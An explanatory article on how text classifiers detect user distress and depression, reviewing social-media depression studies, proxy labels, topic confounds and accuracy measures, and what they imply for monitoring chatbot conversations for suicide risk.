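# Detecting user distress with text classifiers: what social-media depression studies show about monitoring chatbot conversations

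## What does a distress classifier do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A distress classifier is a model that reads text and outputs a score or label for signs of distress. Distress here means serious emotional suffering, including suicidal thoughts, whether or not it appears in the person's words. Researchers have trained such models since the early 2010s, mostly to infer depression from public social-media posts. AI companies now run them on private conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, scans chats for signs of suicide and self-harm and shows a banner with helplines when it finds them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has automated monitoring that can send a conversation to trained reviewers if the user has named a trusted contact. These systems are hard for outsiders to judge because chatbot products detect risk in different and often opaque ways, according to Partnership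 on AI (2026), a non-profit that writes guidance for AI developers.

### From a message to a flag

Suppose someone types this into a chatbot: "What do people say to their family once they've decided not to be here any more?"

The user may be thinking of suicide and trying to put it into words, may be a novelist stuck on a scene, or may want to know whether to worry about something odd a friend said.

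A distress classifier takes text and outputs a score, say 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold in advance, and the classifier flags a message, conversation or user as showing signs of distress if the score is above it. A score of 0.72 would be flagged at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. Users who type the same words get the same score on those words alone, so no threshold can tell them apart. That would take more information, such as the earlier messages in the conversation.

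Whether a flag is a mistake depends on its purpose. Anthropic designs its detection to flag users who express suicidal thoughts, users who want to help someone else, and users working on fiction with significant themes of suicide. Flagging a novelist is not a mistake if the flag only puts a helpline number on the screen, but a company that wanted to count its suicidal users would be wrong to include the second and third groups.

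### Where the score comes from

The simplest method is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists have used for decades, compares each word of a text with more than 100 built-in dictionaries and reports the percentage of words that match each one. A 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion. To flag distress, a researcher still has to set a threshold or feed the percentages into another model. The program counts "mad" as anger even in "he's mad for her". LIWC's *How It Works* argues that such errors seldom matter in a long text, since a happy writer will use other happy words too, but it advises some skepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words. The message above has 16 words, and none is an obvious word for sadness or death, so a word count would probably find nothing.

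Most of the research uses models trained on labelled text instead. The researcher collects examples labelled "depressed" or "not depressed", turns each one into a list of numbers called features, and uses an algorithm to find the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. The features can be LIWC percentages, word frequencies, posting times or follower counts. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018 and found that the number of features ranged from 7 to more than 15,000. The most common algorithm, used in 24 studies, was the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Fourteen studies used neural networks, which can learn their own features from raw text. A trained model can learn that the phrase "not to be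 here any more" is a sign of distress, even though each word in it is harmless. It will also learn any other differences between the two sets of examples, including accidental ones caused by how the researcher collected them.

The newest method is to prompt a general-purpose language model. The operator writes an instruction in plain English, such as "rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that this writer is considering suicide", and sends it with the text. The operator can start without labelled examples, include a whole conversation, and instruct the model to treat fiction differently. The prompt defines distress, so rewording one sentence may change who gets flagged. The operator still needs labelled examples to measure how often the model is right.

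### What a flag may mean

People read at least four different claims into a flag:

- The text mentions distress. The novelist's question qualifies, and so does a suicide-prevention leaflet.
- The writer expresses distress of their own. Someone who reads the conversation can form a view on this, though readers will disagree about jokes and role-play.
- The writer is in distress. This is a fact about a person, and the words may not show it. Someone can be suicidal and ask only for a pasta recipe.
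- The chatbot has done harm, meaning that it caused a worsening of the user's mental state or life, as distinct from distress the user brought to it. To establish that, one needs some idea of how the user would have fared without the chatbot.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the next. A classifier can be built to reflect some of the differences between them. In their review, Chancellor and De Choudhury describe a study by Burnap and colleagues, who worked with an expert on suicide to sort tweets about suicide into six categories, from real disclosures to awareness campaigns. But of the 69 papers in the review that framed their task as classification, 63 used only two categories.

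A flag can apply to a message, a conversation, a person or a population. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. The company now has a model write short notes, called safety summaries, that carry such context into later conversations, which moves the unit of assessment partway from the conversation to the person. In the social-media research, the person was the usual unit. Chancellor and De Choudhury count 47 studies that made predictions about people and 25 that scored posts and then treated the result as a proxy for the account owner's mental state.

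The share also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the two separately. The share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is three times the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, even though the definition for messages is broader. At the largest scale, *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations* (De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz, 2013) proposed using Twitter posts to track depression across whole populations, which doesn't require the model to be right about any particular person.

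### Counting the right and wrong flags

To measure accuracy, researchers need ground truth, which is a measurement they treat as correct, such as a clinical interview or a questionnaire score. They run the classifier on people whose ground truth they know and sort the results into four cells. Here is an invented example with 1,000 users, 100 of whom are in distress according to a questionnaire.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
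|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of users who are truly in distress, is 100/1,000, or 10%. The other measures follow from the cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 80/100 = 80%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 810/900 = 90%.
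- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases: 80/170 = 47%. Machine-learning papers call it precision.
- Accuracy is the share of all users whom it classifies correctly: (80 + 810)/1,000 = 89%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures. A classifier that never flags anyone would be right about all 900 non-cases, giving it 90% accuracy, higher than that of the classifier in the table.

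Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) illustrates this with the example that nearly all dogs have four legs, but a four-legged animal may well not be a dog. In the table, the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of users in distress. People who have to act on flags need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are in distress, here 47%.

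Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a test for prostate cancer. At a low cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3%, so it caught almost every cancer but also flagged almost every man without cancer. At a cut-off three times as high, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 57%. OpenAI says its own detection also has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall (sensitivity).

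AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures accuracy without depending on a choice of threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn case scores higher than a randomly drawn non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.85, a randomly drawn distressed user scores higher than a randomly drawn non-distressed user about 85 times in 100. AUC is useful for comparing two models, but it doesn't show how many flags will be false in practice, because every draw pairs one case with one non-case, however rare cases are.

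All these figures hold only for the unit that the researcher tested, so a classifier with high specificity per message can still wrongly flag many users. Suppose its specificity is 99% per message, and a user who is not distressed sends 100 messages. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real errors cluster, with the novelist setting off many flags and most users none, so the chance for a typical user is probably lower.

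### What the accuracy figures rest on

Every number above is calculated on the assumption that the ground-truth labels are correct. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) explains that the gold standard in clinical psychology is an interview in which a clinician works through set questions. Interviews are expensive, so studies often use questionnaires instead. One of the most common, the PHQ-9, has nine questions about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Each is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. A total of 10 or more is the usual threshold for probable depression.

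The PHQ-9 itself has an error rate. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 44,503 participants, in which a cut-off of 10 gave a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 each against semi-structured interviews, where the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* puts the sensitivity at 0.67 to 0.75 against fully structured interviews, which follow a fixed script. The questionnaire is the same in both comparisons, but researchers treated a different type of interview as the truth.

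Chancellor and De Choudhury found the field weak on construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it claims to capture. "Anxiety", for instance, can mean a group of disorders, a symptom of other disorders, a passing emotion or something looser in everyday speech, and the anxiety studies in their review did not define which sense applied. Shani and Stade add that depression questionnaires may partly pick up general distress or anxiety, which is arguably less of a flaw in a distress detector than in a depression detector. The two-week window seems a bigger mismatch for chatbots, since a person who is coping can be in crisis by the end of an evening.

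External validity is whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. Trevethan advises checking that the people in the test sample match the people the test will later screen. A classifier could measure depression very well among young Americans on Twitter and do badly on anyone else.

### The 2013 Twitter study

*Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013) was one of the field's first papers and already used much of what became its standard method. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 90 cents each to fill in a survey. In autumn 2012, 1,583 people completed it, and 637 of them agreed to share a public Twitter account. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under two minutes and used a second depression questionnaire to screen out careless answers. That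 left 554 people, of whom 476 met the study's conditions on when their depression had begun.

The team used the CES-D, a 20-item questionnaire about the past week with scores from 0 to 60, as ground truth. They set the cut-off at 22 because the customary 16 tends to produce many false positives. This put 171 users in the depressed group and 305 in the comparison group. Oddly, the paper describes all 476 as having reported a diagnosis of depression with a recent onset. Taken literally, this means that people in the comparison group had also been recently diagnosed but had mild symptoms in the week of the survey, so the classifier separates them from people with worse symptoms rather than picking depressed people out of the general public.

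The researchers then collected about 2.2 million tweets, from the year before the reported onset for the depressed group and from the year before the survey for the comparison group. They computed 188 features per user. These covered how much and how late at night people posted, whom they replied to, their emotion words and pronouns (counted with LIWC), their use of depression-related terms and names of antidepressants, and their age, gender, education and income. The depressed group posted 38% less than the comparison group and used first-person pronouns 68% more.

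The best model, a support vector machine, reached a precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.63 and an accuracy of 70% to 72%. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been 64% accurate, six to eight points lower. Most of the signal came from the text of the posts. Depression-related language alone gave an accuracy of 69% and linguistic style alone 68%, while posting activity alone gave 55%, below the 64% baseline.

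These figures are not quite consistent. With 171 depressed users among 476, a recall of 0.63 and a precision of 0.74 imply about 108 correct flags and 37 false ones, and hence an accuracy of 79%. The same precision and recall would give about 70% if half of the tested users were depressed, so perhaps the team balanced the two groups for testing, but the paper doesn't mention it. In that case, the baseline accuracy would be 50%. Specificity would have shown whether the groups were balanced, but the paper doesn't report it. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that studies in this field very rarely did.

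Chancellor and De Choudhury present the 2013 study as a model of construct validity because it defined major depression from the clinical literature and then measured it with an established questionnaire. (De Choudhury is an author of both papers.) The study's external validity is weaker. Its participants were American crowdworkers with public Twitter accounts and a median age of 25, and at least a third of them counted as depressed. According to the same study, 3–5% of men and 8–10% of women in North America have a major depressive episode in a given year.

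## How did the social-media studies decide who was depressed?

The 2013 Twitter study used a questionnaire and had a final sample of 476 participants. Many later studies included thousands of users by relying on proxy labels, which are indirect signs of depression that researchers can collect from public posts without contacting anyone. For example, a user who has joined a depression forum may count as depressed. A classifier trained on that label may learn to recognise depression, or only the habit of posting about it.

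### Who ends up in the depressed group

Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 25 used affiliation, counting people as having the condition if they followed a certain account, used a certain hashtag or belonged to a certain forum. This method also includes relatives, therapists and charities, and it misses people who are ill but don't look for company online.

Seventeen studies used public self-reports, such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Researchers search for phrases like this and then download the rest of each user's posts. The method scales well. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a Reddit dataset with 9,921 users who stated a diagnosis and 107,316 controls. Searching for self-reports leaves out most of the relatives and charities that post about depression, but it finds only people who have seen a doctor, received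 a diagnosis and chosen to announce it. Some announcements are jokes or exaggerations. Even sincere ones are imperfect evidence. Shani and Stade cite research in which people's own reports of a past depression diagnosis agreed only modestly with clinical interviews. The records can also miss an announcement. *WPG-MoE* (2026), a paper on a depression classifier, describes a user whose record said "no self-report" although one of the user's posts announced a diagnosis received two days earlier.

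Some teams have clinicians read the posts around each self-report and keep only the self-reports that look genuine. This removes jokes and other false disclosures but can't add people who never disclosed their depression. Other teams skip the self-report and ask readers to judge the posts directly. In *CNSocialDepress* (2025), a Chinese dataset, certified mental-health professionals drafted and checked the labels. Even expert readers see only the posts, so if someone hides their depression, the readers will label that person healthy.

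Fourteen of the 75 studies used questionnaires, which can identify people who have never seen a doctor or mentioned their mood online, but miss people who won't take part in a study or share their account. Clinical diagnosis is the strongest label and was the rarest. Only one study used diagnostic codes from medical records. This label misses everyone who never sought care and includes patients whose treatment has worked.

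The studies also had to label a comparison group. Twenty-three drew it at random from the platform, and 22 chose people who had not disclosed a condition. With either method, depressed people who don't disclose their depression can be labeled mentally healthy. Many studies combined labeling methods, so the counts overlap, but 33 of the 75 accepted their initial labels without checking them.

### Testing proxy labels on patients

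Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, checked three of these proxies against clinical diagnosis. They studied schizophrenia, not depression. They trained four models:

- The affiliation model learned from 861 Twitter followers of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers, and 539 controls.
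- The self-report model learned from 412 Twitter users who had stated a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and 345 controls.
- The appraised self-report model learned from 153 users whose statements looked genuine to two psychiatrists, and 107 controls. The psychiatrists read each statement along with the ten posts before it and the ten after.
- The patient model learned from 68 people whom clinicians had diagnosed and 46 healthy controls whom researchers had screened for psychiatric disorders. These participants donated their Facebook or Twitter archives.

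The team set aside another 20 patients and 9 healthy controls to test all four models. Every model started from the same kinds of features: the 500 most frequent words and short phrases, plus LIWC's word categories.

Before the patient test, the team measured each model by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The test labels are the same kind as the training labels, so the affiliation model's cross-validation score measures how well it identifies followers of a support organisation, whether or not they have schizophrenia.

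| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the patient test | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy controls flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

(The counts follow from the paper's percentages. Its chart for the patient model seems to have its labels swapped, but the text gives six missed patients, which fits the 14 here.)

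The affiliation model had the best cross-validation score but did worst on patients, and the model ranking last in cross-validation did best on them. The appraised model found the most patients, but only by flagging 23 of the 29 people. It classified 16 of the 29 correctly (55%), whereas flagging everyone would have been correct for 69%.

### What an AUC below 0.5 means

An AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing. The affiliation model scores a random patient above a random healthy control only about 20 times in 100. Its scores reflect a real difference between the groups, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give an AUC of 0.80, close to that of the patient model, though nobody could know to reverse them without checking them against diagnosed patients.

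The words the model relied on suggest how this happened. "Mental health", "illness", "stigma" and "thanks" raised its score, while "I'm" lowered it. This pattern seems to fit the accounts of campaigners or charities, which post a lot about illness and little about themselves. In the patient model, by contrast, "I'm" counted slightly towards schizophrenia.

Ernala and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. The affiliation model, which put a lot of weight on the word "mental", flagged a healthy control who had written about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes and had joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. The appraised model flagged another healthy control who often used the words "creepy", "hell", "jesus" and "help" in casual conversation or when discussing pop culture. It had learned these words from people who were describing symptoms, writing about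 their faith or asking for support.

The affiliation model missed one patient who swore a lot. It treated swearing as a sign of health, presumably because support organisations and their followers seldom swear. The appraised model missed another patient, who posted mostly about travel and hobbies rather than the personal struggles it had learned to detect. A better label might not have helped with this patient, since the posts may have contained no sign of illness.

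### How far the patient test can be trusted

With only 20 patients and 9 controls, a model that guessed at random would get an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of test sets. The scores of 0.38 and 0.51 could both come from guessing, so the test can't really show that the psychiatrists' appraisal helped. The affiliation model's 0.20 falls outside the range, so its reversal is probably not due to chance.

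A bigger problem is that the platform changed along with the label. The proxy models learned from public Twitter accounts, but 99% of the posts in the patient dataset came from Facebook, and the patients' accounts were largely private. The team tried to rule out a platform effect by turning the words people used on each site into vectors and comparing them. The similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls, on a scale where 1 is identical, and they concluded that the two sources were equivalent. Yet when they later compared the proxy datasets with the patient data, they treated a similarity of 0.91 as the largest mismatch of the three. The two calculations differ somewhat, but 0.84 is still weak evidence that the sources were equivalent.

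The patient model's AUC of 0.82 is not evidence that it would work at another hospital. Its test was easier than the other models' because its training and test data came from the same recruitment. Also, 83% of the patients donated Facebook data, compared with 58% of the controls, so the model may have identified patients partly by telling Facebook posts from tweets.

So both label error and the change of platform could have contributed to the fall from 0.95 to 0.20, and the study's results don't show how much each did. The platform alone doesn't easily explain why the affiliation model did so much worse than the other two, since all three were trained on Twitter data and given the same test. We don't know whether the gap would be as wide for depression. Depression is far more common and people discuss it more openly, so public posts about it might be closer to what patients write.

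### Old diagnoses

A label that was correct when collected can also become outdated. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) revisited a widely used 2015 Twitter dataset of 477 users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 872 controls. They traced 444 of the users with a disclosed diagnosis and 172 of the controls, collected their tweets up to 2021, and divided them into three periods of three years.

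A doctoral student then read up to 30 tweets per person for each period, selected because they had most raised a classifier's estimate that the person was depressed. The student looked for signs that matched the standard diagnostic criteria for depression. In 2012–2015, 164 of the 215 people sampled from the depression group (76%) showed at least some evidence of depression, compared with 49 of 107 (46%) in 2015–2018 and 31 of 79 (39%) in 2018–2021. The share with strong evidence fell from 63% in the first period to 20% in the last. If a researcher labels someone's tweets from 2020 as "depressed" because of a disclosure in 2014, those tweets will more likely than not show no visible evidence of depression.

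In the first period, 3 of the 83 controls (4%) showed strong evidence of depression and 15 (18%) showed at least some.

These percentages are rough. Two other readers checked a subsample, and agreement was only 0.44 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence of depression may also have faded because people stopped tweeting about it, rather than because they recovered. Still, clinicians know that depression can come and go, and Shani and Stade cite studies in which people moved above and below the diagnostic threshold from one week to the next.

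The classifier did only slightly worse on the later tweets, even though the signs of depression had faded in half of the cases. When Harrigian and Dredze trained and tested it within a single period, its AUC was 0.71 for the first period, 0.66 for the second and 0.68 for the third. The classifier is probably using something else about these people to separate the groups.

The team had tried to filter out the more obvious differences, such as the larger number of fan accounts for singers like Harry Styles and Demi Lovato in the depression group. Users in that group still tended to overshare, writing openly about family conflicts, sex and drug use. People who announce a diagnosis in public seem to differ from other depressed people in ways that can outlast the depression.

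### Labels and reporting in recent studies

Most studies still use proxy labels. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles published since 2021. In 104 of them (76%), the labels came from forum membership, hashtags, keywords or users' self-descriptions. Another 19 combined automatic labelling with human checks. Only seven used questionnaires and six used clinical or service records, so fewer than one study in ten had labels from outside the platform.

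*AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 67 studies into different categories and found a similar pattern. About three quarters of the labels came from human annotation, which here includes tags derived from forums, and about 18% came from questionnaires or clinicians.

Studies with stronger labels are hard to find. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, accepted only clinical diagnoses and the PHQ-9 as labels. Of the 451 articles that reached their full-text stage, they rejected 253 because of the labels, and after further exclusions they had 11 left. Among the 15 models in those articles, the average correlation between prediction and label was 0.69 for models with clinicians' labels and 0.50 for those with PHQ-9 labels. This difference could come from the type of text rather than the labels, because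 seven of the eight models with clinicians' labels read transcripts of speech, while all seven with PHQ-9 labels read written text such as messages and posts.

Weak reporting makes all of this harder to check. Tang and colleagues found that only 27% of the model results in their review came with enough figures to recalculate performance on a common scale. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) examined 47 studies for bias. About 80% of them used convenience samples or keyword searches. Eight either didn't separate training data from test data properly or didn't explain how they did, and 19 didn't report their models' settings. Another problem was that 27 neither dealt with negation nor used a model that could pick it up from context, so their classifiers could have read "not happy" as "happy".

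Depression does seem to be detectable in language when researchers measure it independently of the text. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) pooled 43 studies that used questionnaires or clinical diagnoses as ground truth and found an average accuracy of 80%. In the 16 studies where they could calculate a fairer measure, the average of sensitivity and specificity, the result was 71%. They left out studies that relied only on social media, partly because many of the labels in those studies are circular. An annotator reads a post to decide whether the writer is depressed, and the classifier then predicts that decision from the same post.

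### The proxy label in chatbot monitoring

Chatbot conversations don't include a record of forum membership, and few users begin by stating their diagnosis. Tests of distress classifiers on these conversations usually use a judgment based on the transcript in place of ground truth. The judgment comes from a human rater, sometimes a clinician, or from another language model, neither of which has any contact with the user.

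The nearest equivalent in the social-media research is the appraised self-report, where experts judge whether a person's self-report is genuine. The psychiatrists who worked with Ernala and colleagues could not ask anyone about their symptoms or look up their medical history. They agreed well on which self-reports were genuine, with an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1. Yet the model trained on their judgements flagged eight of the nine healthy controls. The change of platform may explain some of that, but high agreement shows only that the raters read the text in the same way, not that they were right about the person.

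A rater's careful reading of the transcript is reasonable ground truth for whether the writer expresses distress, but only a proxy for whether the writer is in distress. Using it as that proxy will tend to make the classifier look better than it is, because the rater and the classifier work from the same words. If both are language models, they may also share habits of interpretation and both mistake a novelist's question for a confession. The error is hardest to notice when the words are harmless. If a suicidal user asks only for a pasta recipe, the rater will mark the conversation as safe, the classifier will leave it unflagged, and the test will count this as correct.

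## Do the classifiers pick up distress, or talk about distress?

People who are not distressed can still write alarming words. Nurses, campaigners and friends of depressed people may write about depression every week without being depressed themselves, and a novelist may do so while drafting a scene with a chatbot. Scoring the topic of a text as if it were the writer's feelings is an error called the topic confound.

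### How a model learns the subject

A Spanish dataset that Laguna and Araque (2023), in *A Cost-aware Study of Depression Language on Social Media*, used to train their models shows how this can happen. Half of its 2,000 texts are tweets that other researchers picked by hand because they were depressive. The other half are random tweets in Spanish. A model trained on such data can go wrong in four steps:

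1. The two halves differ in mood, but they also differ in subject, because random tweets can be about anything.
2. The algorithm uses whatever separates the halves. Words like "depression" and "therapist" are easy to learn, so it may need little else.
3. The researcher tests the model on tweets held back from the same collection. These differ in subject in the same way, so the model scores well even if it has learned nothing about mood.
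4. On new data, the model flags people who discuss depression and misses depressed people who write about football.

The test in step 3 can't reveal the problem, because that takes a label from outside the text, such as a questionnaire score or a diagnosis. The affiliation model that Ernala and colleagues tested on patients probably failed because of this problem, but the change from Twitter to Facebook makes it hard to be sure.

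### The same people with two labels

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, measured depression and eight other aspects of mental health in the same group of Twitter users. They recruited 1,450 people, mostly through an online work platform that paid them €2.50 each, and kept the 1,006 who passed an attention check and had at least five days of tweets, with at least half of the tweets in English. Each participant filled in nine questionnaires, one on depression and the others on generalised anxiety, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, eating disorders, apathy, impulsivity, alcohol abuse and schizotypy (a tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions).

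The team ran each person's past year of Twitter activity through LIWC, the word-counting program. They trained a model on 70% of the participants to predict depression scores from the word counts, and tested it on the other 30%. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the text explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a model with this correlation ranks the more depressed of two random people higher about 55 times in 100. Age and gender alone did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.20, and adding the text raised that to 0.22.

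The test group had only about 300 people, so the text model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.27, and even 0.27 would be weak.

Next, the team turned the task into a yes-or-no question and defined "depressed" in two ways. The first definition covered participants whose questionnaire score was above the usual cut-off. The second covered participants with at least one post containing a word that begins with "depress".

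| Who counts as depressed | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score above the cut-off | 0.57 | 57% | 52% | 63% |
| At least one post with a "depress" word | 0.83 | 83.6% | 76.9% | 88.9% |

(The first row matches the paper's result for the 476 participants who wrote the most. For all 1,006, the AUC was 0.56 and the accuracy 58%.)

Both models used the same kind of algorithm and the same word categories on the same pool of people, so the label is the main difference between them. The gap can't be explained by how rare cases were either, because the keyword rule classed 44% of participants as cases and the paper's figures imply that the questionnaire cut-off classed roughly 45%. The remaining explanation is circularity, since the label in the second row comes from the text that the model reads.

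The team had tried to limit this by deleting every day on which a participant used a "depress" word, about 2% of all days, before training. The model could still identify the cases, which were defined by their use of that word, so people who tweet about depression seem to write differently on other days too. But only half of these people scored above the questionnaire cut-off, not much more than the share in the whole sample.

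Part of the 0.83 may reflect how much participants wrote, rather than their mood or subject. They wrote between 43 and 163,700 words over the year, and those who wrote more had more chances to use a given word at least once. Word count was also one of the model's features.

### One model, many disorders

Kelley and colleagues compared the depression model's predictions with scores on the other eight questionnaires, without retraining it. The correlation was 0.21 for generalised anxiety, 0.19 for schizotypy and 0.16 for social anxiety, so the model predicted all three at least as well as it predicted depression. The correlations were weaker for eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive symptoms (both 0.12) and apathy (0.11), and the model had no real predictive power for alcohol abuse or impulsivity. Given the size of the test group, the gap between 0.16 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance,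 but there is no sign that the model was specific to depression.

One reason is that the conditions overlap. The paper cites a finding that people with major depression are 8.2 times as likely as others to have generalised anxiety disorder. Another is that the best-known verbal signs of depression aren't specific to it. *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) compared Reddit users who reported a diagnosis of any of nine conditions with users who reported none. All nine groups used "I" and "me" more than the comparison group, by 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations. The figure for depression was 0.23, the same as for post-traumatic stress disorder and slightly below those for anxiety and eating disorders.

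If a flag only shows a helpline number, it makes little difference whether the user is depressed or anxious. The distinction matters more if a company reports the share of its users who are "depressed", or if the chatbot should respond differently to strange beliefs than to low mood. Even so, confusing two disorders is a less serious error than confusing talk about distress with distress itself. A monitor for general distress that labels an anxious user as depressed has still flagged someone who is struggling, but one that responds to the topic may flag a nurse who is only discussing depression.

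### Taking the subject out of the data

The most direct remedy is to delete the posts about mental health and see what the model can do with the rest. Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, did this for a Reddit dataset called RSDD. They searched for statements of a depression diagnosis, and three lay readers checked each one to weed out hypotheticals, negations and quotations. They then removed every post by a diagnosed user that was in a mental-health forum or contained a term related to depression. Each diagnosed user got about 12 controls who posted in similar forums and about as often. The result was 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 controls. (*AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* gives slightly higher counts for what seems to be the same dataset.)

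The best model, a neural network that read up to 1,500 posts per person, had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.57. Its F1 score, a kind of average of the two that is high only if both are, was 0.65. Flagging everyone in this dataset would give an F1 of about 0.15, so plenty of signal was left after the cleaning. The phrases that contributed most included "my whole", "sometimes i" and "i'm so sorry", none of which is about depression.

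SMHD, the dataset with nine conditions, applied the same idea with a longer list of terms, including the names of the conditions and general words such as "diagnosis". The best F1 for depression was 0.54. When a model also had to identify which of the nine conditions a user had, the best F1 fell to 0.28. Overlap between the conditions probably contributed, but the task is also harder in itself, and some conditions had few users to learn from.

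A score of 0.65 on cleaned data doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects depression, because deleting the posts doesn't change how the researchers chose the people. The diagnosed users had all announced a diagnosis, while the controls had never used a mental-health term. Cohan and colleagues noticed that such controls are unusual, since diagnosed users were more likely to use words like "depressed" in almost any forum, even one about politics. A model could therefore still be separating people who are open about their mental health from people who never mention it. Kelley and colleagues deleted the keyword days in much the same way, and their keyword model still had an AUC of 0.83 on a label that was only weakly related to questionnaire scores.

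The same doubt applies to *Linguistic Indicators of Mental Health Status on Twitter* (2019), which reports that removing self-reported diagnoses did not significantly reduce accuracy. The paper presents this as evidence that models can identify people who don't discuss their diagnosis. But people who announced a diagnosis may write differently from people who kept quiet, even in the text that remains after the announcement is removed.

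Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text*, also restricted the subject matter, with the aim of detecting depression in people who may not discuss it because of stigma. They drew their depressed group from Reddit's depression forum and their controls from AskReddit, a forum for general questions. Their model had an AUC of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.73. The two groups still came from different forums, so they may differ in style and interests as well as in mood.

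### Tying the model to symptoms

Another approach is to leave the data unchanged and limit what the model can use. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) built nine small classifiers, one for each symptom in the PHQ-9. To train the sleep classifier, for example, they collected posts that matched patterns such as "can't sleep", then dropped those that were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about someone else. As counterexamples they used posts that mentioned sleep without the symptom, and posts in which they had changed "I" to "she". This trains the classifier to identify who has the symptom, which a model that learns only the topic can't do. A second model then decided whether the user was depressed from the nine symptom scores alone.

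For comparison, the team also trained an unconstrained BERT model, an early language model, on the full text. They trained both this model and the constrained one on each of three Reddit datasets and tested them on all three. TRT is their reconstruction of the Wolohan dataset, and eRisk is a smaller set built from self-reported diagnoses, with the mental-health posts left in. The table shows the AUCs.

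| Trained on | Tested on | Unconstrained model | Symptom scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The unconstrained model did better than the symptom model whenever the training and test data came from the same dataset. But its AUC fell from 0.98 on TRT to 0.66 on RSDD, and its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.22. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it had learned the topics or style of AskReddit. The symptom model's scores fell less, to an AUC of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.35. Counting the posts that matched a symptom pattern, without a trained model, also gave an F1 of 0.35.

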